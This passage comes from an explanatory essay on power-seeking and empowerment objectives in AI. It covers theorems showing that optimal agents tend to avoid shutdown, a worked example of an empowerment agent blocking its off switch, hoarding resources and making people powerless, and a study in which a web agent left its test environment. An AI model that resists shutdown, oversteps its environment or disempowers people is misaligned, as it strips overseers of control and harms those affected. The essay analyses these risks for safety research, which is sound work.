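The agent must also be able to choose among the three outcomes. If the junction sent it to one of them at random, going right would still give 1.58 bits of path entropy, but empowerment at the junction would fall to zero. A patient agent could then expect only the average of the three rewards instead of the best one, so with evenly spread rewards, going right would be better only half the time. In this example, an agent with an unknown goal behaves more like one that seeks empowerment than like one that seeks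 varied paths.

### Swapping the rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of counting into a general theory. (Alexander Turner is not the Turner who studied flocks.) They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

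R is a reward function, which gives every state a number. V* is the highest discounted total the agent could collect under R, starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the left end state has a power of ½, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of ¾, the average of the best of three draws.

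Their main results do not require random rewards. Every reward function that makes going left best, such as 10 for the left end state and nothing elsewhere, has a counterpart that makes going right best. We get the counterpart by swapping the left end state's reward with that of an end state on the right. Going right must therefore be at least as good as going left for at least half of the ways to assign the same numbers to the states.

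The swap works because the options on the right include a copy of those on the left. Turner and colleagues call this a symmetry of the environment. They prove that where such a symmetry exists, most reward functions favour the side with more options, and that this side usually has more power.

The fork allows three swaps, one for each end state on the right, so the share there is three-quarters instead of half. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves the same stronger bound for a small world with one dead end and three other states where the agent can stay. It suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make dying immediately the best choice in the video game *Pac-Man*.

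The argument also applies to shutdown. If shutdown leads to one end state and staying on leaves many others reachable, then staying on is optimal for a patient agent under most reward functions. Like the agents that maximised empowerment or occupancy, this agent needs no reward term for survival.

Turner and colleagues prefer their measure to empowerment, partly because empowerment, as usually defined, depends only on where the agent can end up. Suppose an agent will be in one of two rooms today and one of two others tomorrow. In one world, today's room determines tomorrow's, while in another the agent can choose each room freely. Its empowerment is one bit in both worlds, whether measured over one day or two, but it can satisfy more combinations of preferences in the second. Turner and colleagues use a similar example and acknowledge that measuring empowerment over whole paths might solve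 the problem.

### Which goals count

What "most reward functions" means depends on how one counts them. Turner and colleagues give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but designers usually try to write a good reward function, as the paper acknowledges. Even so, it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The count also depends on how finely the model divides the world. If the three end states on the right differ only in wall colour, and the agent's goal ignores colour, they all have the same reward, so going right is best only half the time. If the model instead splits the left end state into five variants that the agent can choose between, going right is best in only three cases out of eight. Similarly, an occupancy agent's preference for life depended on how many actions the designer listed for the dead state.

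A state that offers more power may take longer to reach. In one example from Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a state with a power of ¾, and going north-east leads to one with a power of ⅔. Going north-east is still optimal in two-thirds of cases, because most reward functions give the agent no reason to take the longer route north.

The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks are only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

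They also give an example in which learning changes the result. One branch has two end states that are easy to find. The other has three, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. An agent that knows the whole world has more power in the second branch, but one that learns by trial and error has more power in the first in practice, because it will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. The theorems describe the best behaviour for a reward function, and a system trained on that reward may behave differently.

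### Worth having, but worth pursuing?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to what an agent is likely to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few people try to become billionaires, because they would have to give up a great deal and would probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk.

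To test the thesis, Gallow imagines an ideally rational agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which acts it would prefer. For any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. This matches the version of the fork where the outcome at the junction is random.

He does find three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can choose between two acts with certain outcomes and a third that is a coin toss between two other outcomes. If its desires for the four outcomes follow the same bell curve, each certain act is best in about 35% of cases and the coin toss in about 30%. The coin toss does slightly worse because the average value of two outcomes is less likely to be extremely high than the value of one.

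The second bias is towards keeping its present desires, and the third is towards acts that allow more choices later. The third bias matches the result at the fork, but Gallow does not equate it with a bias towards survival, resources or power. None of the three end states on the right has to involve a longer life or more money than the one on the left. He also points out that having more options can have drawbacks, such as the time it takes to choose or the resentment of others who have fewer. The theorems leave out these drawbacks unless the modeller includes them in the modelled world.

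Gallow therefore largely agrees with Turner and colleagues about the mathematics of the fork, but they disagree about how much real decisions resemble it. The theorems predict that an agent will gather resources only if the resources lead to more of the outcomes that its possible goals distinguish between, and if getting them is not too much of a detour. Gallow thinks only empirical work can establish how dangerous such agents would be.

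Other critics question the reasoning behind the thesis. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts do not support the alarming conclusions. This is less of a problem at the fork, where the model defines exactly how much reward each choice brings. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. That would remove goal preservation from Bostrom's list, but it would not affect the case for keeping options open while the goal stays the same.

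### Control that serves no goal

An agent needs a certain amount of control to be able to achieve many different goals, but having a lot of control doesn't guarantee that it can achieve any of its goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove this in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They consider a person who has one of several possible goals and a robot that doesn't know which. They measure how reliably the person could achieve each goal by pursuing it, then compare this with the person's empowerment over whole paths.

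The two are linked by *goal revelation*, the number of bits that an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. If the person reliably achieves whichever goal they pursue, and no path satisfies two goals, the observer can work out the goal from the result. Reliable success therefore guarantees a minimum amount of goal revelation. The goal can influence events only through the person's actions, so events cannot reveal more about the goal than those actions can convey. This gives

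minimum set by success ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment.

By the same reasoning, if an agent at the junction can reliably reach whichever of three end states it prefers, and each is equally likely to be its favourite, its empowerment is at least log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

A person can have high empowerment without being able to achieve any of their goals. Suppose there are four goals and three steps, and a robot chooses what the person controls. If it gives them seven switches unrelated to the goals, they can flip one switch or none at each step. This allows 8³, or 512, possible histories and gives nine bits of empowerment, but the person cannot achieve any of the goals. If the robot instead freezes the switches and lets the person reach the goals, they can go to any one of the four at any of the three steps, or to none. Every goal is then achievable, but there are only 13 possible histories,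 or 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would give them the switches.

Goal revelation can also be high when the person always fails. Suppose two buttons each bring about the intended goal 90% of the time, and someone secretly swaps the wiring. A person who keeps pressing the old buttons will never get what they want, but an observer who knows about the swap can still learn 0.9 bits about the person's goal, as before. The person keeps failing only if they don't switch to the other button.

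Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and no useless switches or swapped controls. Empowerment and goal revelation tended to rise together, but the same state scored highest on both in only 58% of environments. They report that the language model Claude drafted the text of their preprint and carried out the derivations, but the switch example is easy to check independently because it requires only counting.

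### When the agent can wait

An agent that seeks only options behaves differently from one with a goal if it can also wait at the junction. The junction then has four possible outcomes, or two bits of empowerment, while each exit leads to a state with zero bits. An empowerment agent will therefore wait forever, while an agent that prefers one of the three end states will leave for it.

Turner and colleagues prove that patient agents with most reward functions tend not to stay forever in any particular place if they could settle elsewhere. In one of their examples, a robot idles in the exact centre of a room, which few goals would make the best place to remain. However, the greedy empowerment agent in the room of 25 cells walked to the centre and stayed there.

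An agent with a goal may also have a good reason to wait. Suppose one of the three end states contains a prize worth 1, and after ten steps a signal will reveal which one. If the agent leaves now, it has a one in three chance of finding the prize, so leaving is worth about 0.33. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting for the signal is worth about 0.90. Waiting is still better even if the signal takes as long as 109 steps.

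The table compares four agents at the fork. The last one follows the maximum occupancy principle with a discount factor of 0.9 and seeks variety only in its actions.

| Agent | At the fork | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Knows which end state on the right it prefers | Goes right | Leaves at once |
| Knows the prize is on the right but not where | Goes right | Waits for the signal, then leaves |
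| Seeks empowerment | Goes right | Waits forever |
| Seeks varied actions | Goes right with probability 91% | Waits with probability 77% at each step |

The occupancy agent will probably leave within three steps, even though it doesn't prefer any end state. As at the two doors, it sometimes takes a dead end because this makes its choices more varied. A single departure could therefore look like the pursuit of a goal, but repeated trials would show that the agent uses all three exits equally often.

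Seeing an agent go right is only weak evidence that it seeks empowerment. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to seek empowerment or to have a favourite place, chosen at random from the four end states and the junction. An agent that seeks empowerment always goes right, and an agent with a favourite place goes right in four of the five cases. Seeing the agent go right therefore raises the probability that it seeks empowerment from 50% to only 56%.

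If the agent then waits for one step, the probability rises to 83%, provided the observer knows the agent has nothing left to learn. The remaining 17% is the chance that its favourite place is the junction itself. If the agent may be expecting a signal, it could wait a hundred steps without showing whether it wants the prize or only the options.

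## What do these results show about goals in AI systems?

The simulated agents show that an AI system can have purposes of its own without being given a task. Nobody told the mouse to lure the cat away from the food, or the agents in the block world to protect themselves from lava, but they did so repeatedly because it served a general objective. Whether these outcomes were goals or only means to one depends on the account of goals, but the behaviour was purposeful enough to matter to anyone sharing a world with such an agent.

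These agents did have something to maximise, which is the best defence of the assumption that a system without a stated task will do nothing in particular. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues scored an agent only on how closely it followed a uniform default policy, it wandered at random and soon died. Even a general objective may produce no particular behaviour, as when every cell of a room offers the same empowerment. The assumption is therefore reasonable for a system with no objective and no habits from training, but a system without a stated task may still have either.

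The simulations are not evidence that goals can arise without optimisation, because every program maximised something. The best candidate for an exception is Charlesworth and Turner's neural network, which controlled a flock without searching possible futures. But it was trained to minimise its errors in copying agents that did search, so the optimisation had happened earlier.

Goal-like behaviour may still be possible without optimisation. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, and returns there after a push, although nothing in the bowl compares possible outcomes. The agents that balance poles and look for food provide no further evidence of goal-like behaviour without optimisation.

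### Is intelligence the pursuit of open options?

Wissner-Gross draws a much larger conclusion from his work. He describes intelligence in Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) as a process that attempts to capture "future histories", the possible futures available to a system. He calls the idea "a grand unified theory of intelligence", and he made a similar case in a talk that year, *A new equation for intelligence*. On this view, a machine becomes intelligent by seeking control, rather than starting to seek control after it becomes intelligent.

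There is some support for the idea that goal-like behaviour can emerge from a general objective such as keeping options open. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will need benefits from avoiding dead ends, and one simple rule produced sensible behaviour in several very different simulations. Hibbard's Othello program also became much stronger once it counted its available moves.

But the rule only works in a system with a good deal of intelligence to begin with. According to Inside Science, a system must predict future histories very quickly to behave intelligently under this proposal. In the simulations, the program already had the equations of motion. The objective only determined how the program used its predictions. With a different objective, it could have used the same predictions to hold the pole at a slant.

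Acting intelligently also often means giving up options. A chess player who delivers checkmate ends the game and has no further moves. A program designed only to keep its future moves open would put off winning for as long as it could, unless its designer also modelled what happens after the game. The empowerment agent that waits forever at the junction has the same problem.

The usual opposing view is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which he set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could use these skills to cure diseases, make paperclips or keep its options open. If Wissner-Gross were right, a machine that used them brilliantly to make paperclips would either not count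 as intelligent or would really be trying to keep its options open.

The simulations mildly support Bostrom's view. Jung and colleagues' pendulum swung up just as skilfully when the objective was empowerment as when it was a penalty for deviating from the vertical, and Shah and Tiomkin used the same planner for two different objectives. But in these programs the objective is a separate piece of code that anyone can replace. In a trained neural network, the same training shapes both skills and tendencies, so it is harder to change one without changing the other.

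Some critics of the thesis think a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise what is worth doing and be motivated to do it. Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence largely avoids this objection, since a machine could plan very well without caring about moral truths. Müller and Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), object to the narrow definition itself. They argue that a machine with general intelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, and that arguments for AI risk switch between the narrow and general meanings of intelligence. The thesis is also limited to which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and doesn't cover which ones training is likely to produce.

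None of these objections supports Wissner-Gross. Critics who think intelligence is connected to goals link intelligence to good judgement about what matters, and an agent that only counts its options does not exercise that judgement.

### How developers train language models

These results also don't show that today's language models acquire goals as the simulated agents do. A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, the model processes a huge amount of text, mostly written by people. For each token in the text, it receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it had given to that token.

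The maximum occupancy principle rewards an agent with −ln p for each action, where p is the probability that the agent chooses it, so the agent gains by being unpredictable. Language models are trained with the same expression as a penalty, applied to words that people wrote, so they gain by predicting those words. Much of this text is about people trying to finish a project, win an argument or get out of danger. To predict it well, a model has to learn how people with such goals talk and act.

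Developers then train the model on example answers, and usually also with reinforcement learning. The score for an answer may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. A common objective is

average of r(answer) − β D(π‖π₀).

Here r is the score, π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the model before this stage, and β sets how strongly to discourage departures from π₀. If every answer received the same score, the best policy would be π₀, just as the agent scored against a default policy did best by following the default. But the default here is behaviour learned from human text rather than a random walk, and that behaviour already includes many purposes.

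Some developers also add an *entropy bonus*, which is easily confused with maximum occupancy. It rewards the model for spreading its probability over several tokens at each position in the text. This helps keep the model from settling too early on one way of answering.

For example, suppose a model can begin with token A, which has one possible continuation, or token B, which has four. The usual bonus treats each choice separately, so it does not reward the model for choosing a token that opens up more choices later. On its own, it makes A and B equally likely, which gives the whole sequence two bits of entropy. Maximising the entropy of the whole sequence would mean choosing B 80% of the time, which makes all five sequences equally likely and gives 2.32 bits.

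Some algorithms count later entropy, including the one that trained the four-legged robot. But in a language model, even this would reward varied wording, which is different from having more options in the world. The model could phrase the same refusal in a hundred ways without changing anything else, whereas a single short command might delete a database.

The best argument for the inference is that models might learn to keep their options open as a means to other ends. Reinforcement learning on long tasks could reward this, because many goals are easier to reach with more resources or time. The models would then behave like the simulated agents, but the behaviour would come from task rewards.

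Training can also work against a general goal such as keeping options open. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) points out that developers typically optimise agents to complete a task in few interactions, so the agents often miss details of their environment. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and each action serves that reward. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports that language-model agents consistently find unexpected information relevant to their task, and then ignore it. An agent that wanted more ways to affect its surroundings would have had a reason to use that information.

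### Language-model agents without a task

The experiments closest to the simulations give a language model tools but no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each. The agents could store and search notes and message a human operator. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent's output at the end of one cycle became its input for the next. Szeider's prompt stated that the agent had no external task and could do what it wanted.

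All 18 agents found something to do. Seven set up projects, four ran experiments on their own behaviour, and seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. One agent designed an algorithm based on ant colonies, wrote code for it, then looked for bugs. What an agent chose to do depended heavily on its model. All six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while all three runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy.

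No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the agents were seeking options, because they had few ways to get any. The differences between models are better evidence against it, because a shared drive for options would not by itself explain why some models wrote code and others wrote philosophy when all had the same tools and prompt. Szeider considers training on human text the most plausible explanation for the behaviour.

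The agents also had some direction. The prompt described them as designed for continuous exploration and told them to choose what to explore. When one agent asked about its purpose, the operator confirmed that the point was to see what it would investigate if left free.

In a larger study, *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found much less activity. They gave ten models access to folders of realistic files, such as a city's budget records or a hospital's staffing plan. The agents could read and write files and run simple programs. In 1,800 runs, the agents received an open-ended prompt such as "Do what you want." They opened the records in 96.9% of these runs, but produced a document or chose a task of their own in only 18.7%. In 80.3%, they wrote no file and carried on until they ran out of turns or time. When asked for a short summary in another 600 runs, they produced something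 in 86.0%.

The models again differed greatly. The share of open-ended runs that produced something ranged from zero for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, although most of the files Apertus wrote were filler. When told to look at the files and "see what needs doing", Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the pending problems in 87% of runs, compared with 3.1% for the other nine models combined. Most of those nine were small or older models, so stronger models may be more active.

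The idle runs don't prove that language models without a task have no purposes. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so Kozachek and Srivastava could only record such a run as inaction. One would expect a model trained as an assistant to wait for instructions. Idleness also doesn't rule out a drive to keep options open, since the simulated agent that walked to the centre of its room then stayed there and did nothing.

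In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) observed the most varied behaviour. They gave 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent spent 30 hours there. The island and the agent's session reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes. Whenever the agent stopped, the program prompted it to continue.

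The agents built towers, climbed hills and tested how objects moved. One used the ring as a basketball hoop and set up cubes as bowling pins. Another drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. They also learned useful techniques. When Cloos and colleagues later asked them to put as many objects as possible on the highest peak, they placed an average of 10.3 there, compared with 3.5 for agents new to the island.

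The agents' notes accounted for at least some of this learning. Most agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough created more cubes. After Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of this from one agent's notes, the number of towers it built in a later test fell from six to two. Some notes also made agents worse. One agent had recorded that it couldn't stack cubes reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once that false belief was gone from its notes.

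The agents' play therefore gave them more options, but this doesn't show that they played in order to get them. One agent threw the ring into the sea, leaving itself one fewer object for the rest of the session, and then built a heart as a memorial. Basketball, bowling and memorials come from human culture, and nothing in the island's physics favours them over other arrangements of cubes.

The instructions also encouraged such behaviour. A file described each agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this file and with a shorter prompt, but the study's play scores and learning tests come from agents that had the file.

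*OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents that used the online chat service Discord. A growing share of their messages counted as spontaneous, and these eventually dominated. But "spontaneous" meant only that nobody had messaged the agent in the previous 15 minutes, so the measure doesn't show what the messages were for. The agents could earn hardly anything themselves, and the experimenters eventually kept them going with an income of $15 a day.

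These studies show that some language models act in organised ways without being given a task. They can't show that the models' purposes arose from a general objective, because the models had already learned purposes from people. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would put a language-model agent in an unfamiliar world where the position with the most control is unrelated to anything people usually pursue. The experimenter could then move that control to another position, as with the clamp and lamps, and see whether the agent follows it.

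### Measuring a language model's control

Researchers can also measure how much control a language-model agent has, whatever it is trying to do. Ji and colleagues call the most control possible from a state *potential empowerment*, and the control that a particular way of behaving gives *effective empowerment*. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates effective empowerment from records of what agents did.

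The method converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that two descriptions of the same situation count as similar. It then trains networks to score how well a later observation can be predicted, first from the present observation alone and then from that observation and the agent's action together. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much information the action carries about the future.

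Song and colleagues first tested this on text versions of a small grid and of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with stacked disks. Both are simple enough that the true empowerment can be calculated, and the estimates followed it closely, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When the agents no longer reasoned in writing before each move, they performed worse, and their empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle.

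The researchers then tested four models on simulated websites. Empowerment was strongly related to success on three of the four kinds of site, but there was no clear relationship on shopping sites, where the agents also had to reason about prices. In 40.6% of its runs on a copy of the forum Reddit, one model left the test environment and visited outside websites, mostly the real Reddit. This raised its estimated empowerment but did not help it finish its tasks.

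In another test, agents had to log in before they could manage a shop. GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, while invalid attempts scored slightly below zero. Negative scores are possible only because the method is approximate. Song and colleagues suggest that jumps in estimated empowerment could reveal when an agent gains unexpected access, without people having to list dangerous actions in advance.

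These results are useful for monitoring, but they aren't evidence that language models want control. The agents had tasks that required them to log in, and the published instructions for the web agents include the address of the page with the passwords. Nothing rewarded an agent for empowerment. Empowerment measures what an agent can do once it has access, so it can't show why the agent logged in. Song and colleagues accept that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent seeks power.

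### Would an agent that seeks only options be safe?

An agent that only tries to keep its options open is attractive in some ways, because it has no fixed target to pursue regardless of the consequences and it tends to avoid irreversible mistakes. The agents in the block world, for example, were careful around lava even though there was no penalty for dying.

Being switched off is irreversible, at least from the agent's point of view. Suppose a running agent can produce any of eight distinguishable outcomes, which gives it three bits of empowerment. If there is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off before it acts, its empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. Blocking the switch would double its empowerment, so the agent would block it if its model of the world included the switch and its horizon were long enough.

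Trying to remove this preference by changing what counts as an option would be a fragile safety measure, because it would depend on getting the count of options exactly right. When choosing between the two doors, the occupancy agent preferred death if the dead state had even one useless action too many.

An occupancy agent also varies its actions most when nothing threatens its own future, and its objective has no term for other people's futures. A household robot with this objective would be careful near a staircase where a fall could break it, but it would handle a kitchen knife almost at random when the knife could hurt only other people. The exception is if injuring them would limit how much the robot could vary its own behaviour later.

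Agents can also come into conflict without hostility, because one agent's options may depend on what another does. The simplest case is a limited resource. Suppose there are ten units of energy, and each unit allows one more choice between two outcomes. An agent that takes all ten has ten bits of empowerment and leaves no energy for the others. If its only objective is to keep its own options open, it has no reason to share.

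An agent that seeks empowerment can conflict with other people even when there are no resources to divide. On the panel of lamps from the first section, suppose a second person has a hidden switch that swaps the two wires. If she swaps them at random half the time, the first person's buttons carry no information. If she swaps them one time in ten, the buttons carry about half a bit, and if someone locks her out of the room, they carry a full bit. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore gains by making other people predictable or powerless. If it can see the position of her switch before it presses a button, it can allow for the swap and doesn't have this reason to lock her out.

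An agent that values varied states has the opposite incentive and may benefit from unpredictable people. But as with the pet behind the fence, the agent gives no weight to their welfare.

### Maximising people's options instead

If control is useful whatever a person's goal, an assistant could try to give people more of it. *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed rewarding an assistant for increasing a person's ability to control their surroundings. The assistant then doesn't have to work out what the person wants, as assistants usually do, and risk doing harm by guessing wrong. In a study, people steered a simulated landing craft with help from an assistant that used a fast approximation of this method.

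Myers, Ellis and colleagues extended the idea to larger worlds in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), including the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked*. Their assistant learns from experience how strongly the person's actions influence later states, and acts to strengthen that influence. Their measure, effective empowerment, doesn't count controls the person never uses. This partly solves the problem of the robot that hands out useless switches, but the measure would still count a switch that the person flips out of boredom.

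Heitzig and Potham start from the goals a person might have. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they propose a measure that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write for one person as

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

C(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they pursued it, with later success discounted. The sum runs over a list of possible goals, and the exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable success counts for more. Suppose there are four goals and ζ is 2. If the person has an even chance of achieving each one, their power is log₂ 1, or zero. If they are certain to achieve two and can't achieve the others, their power is log₂ 2, or one. Control over switches unrelated to any goal doesn't increase their power.

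The assistant now depends on a list of goals and a model of how the person behaves. If the list leaves out something the person cares about, the assistant has no reason to protect it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or this measure would be a safe objective by itself, and they note that a system could game the choice of goals. Heitzig and Potham propose maximising their measure only "softly", so that the assistant favours actions with higher scores without pushing the score as high as possible.

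In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found a further difficulty when they tested assistants in small grid worlds with several simulated people. An assistant that increased one person's empowerment sometimes greatly reduced another's, along with the rewards the other person could earn. For example, it may move an obstacle out of one person's way and into someone else's. Training the assistant on everyone's empowerment reduced this harm, but the person it had originally served then earned less reward.

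Heitzig and Potham address this by giving extra weight to people who have little power. This weighting is a judgement about fairness that someone has to make before the assistant can calculate anything.
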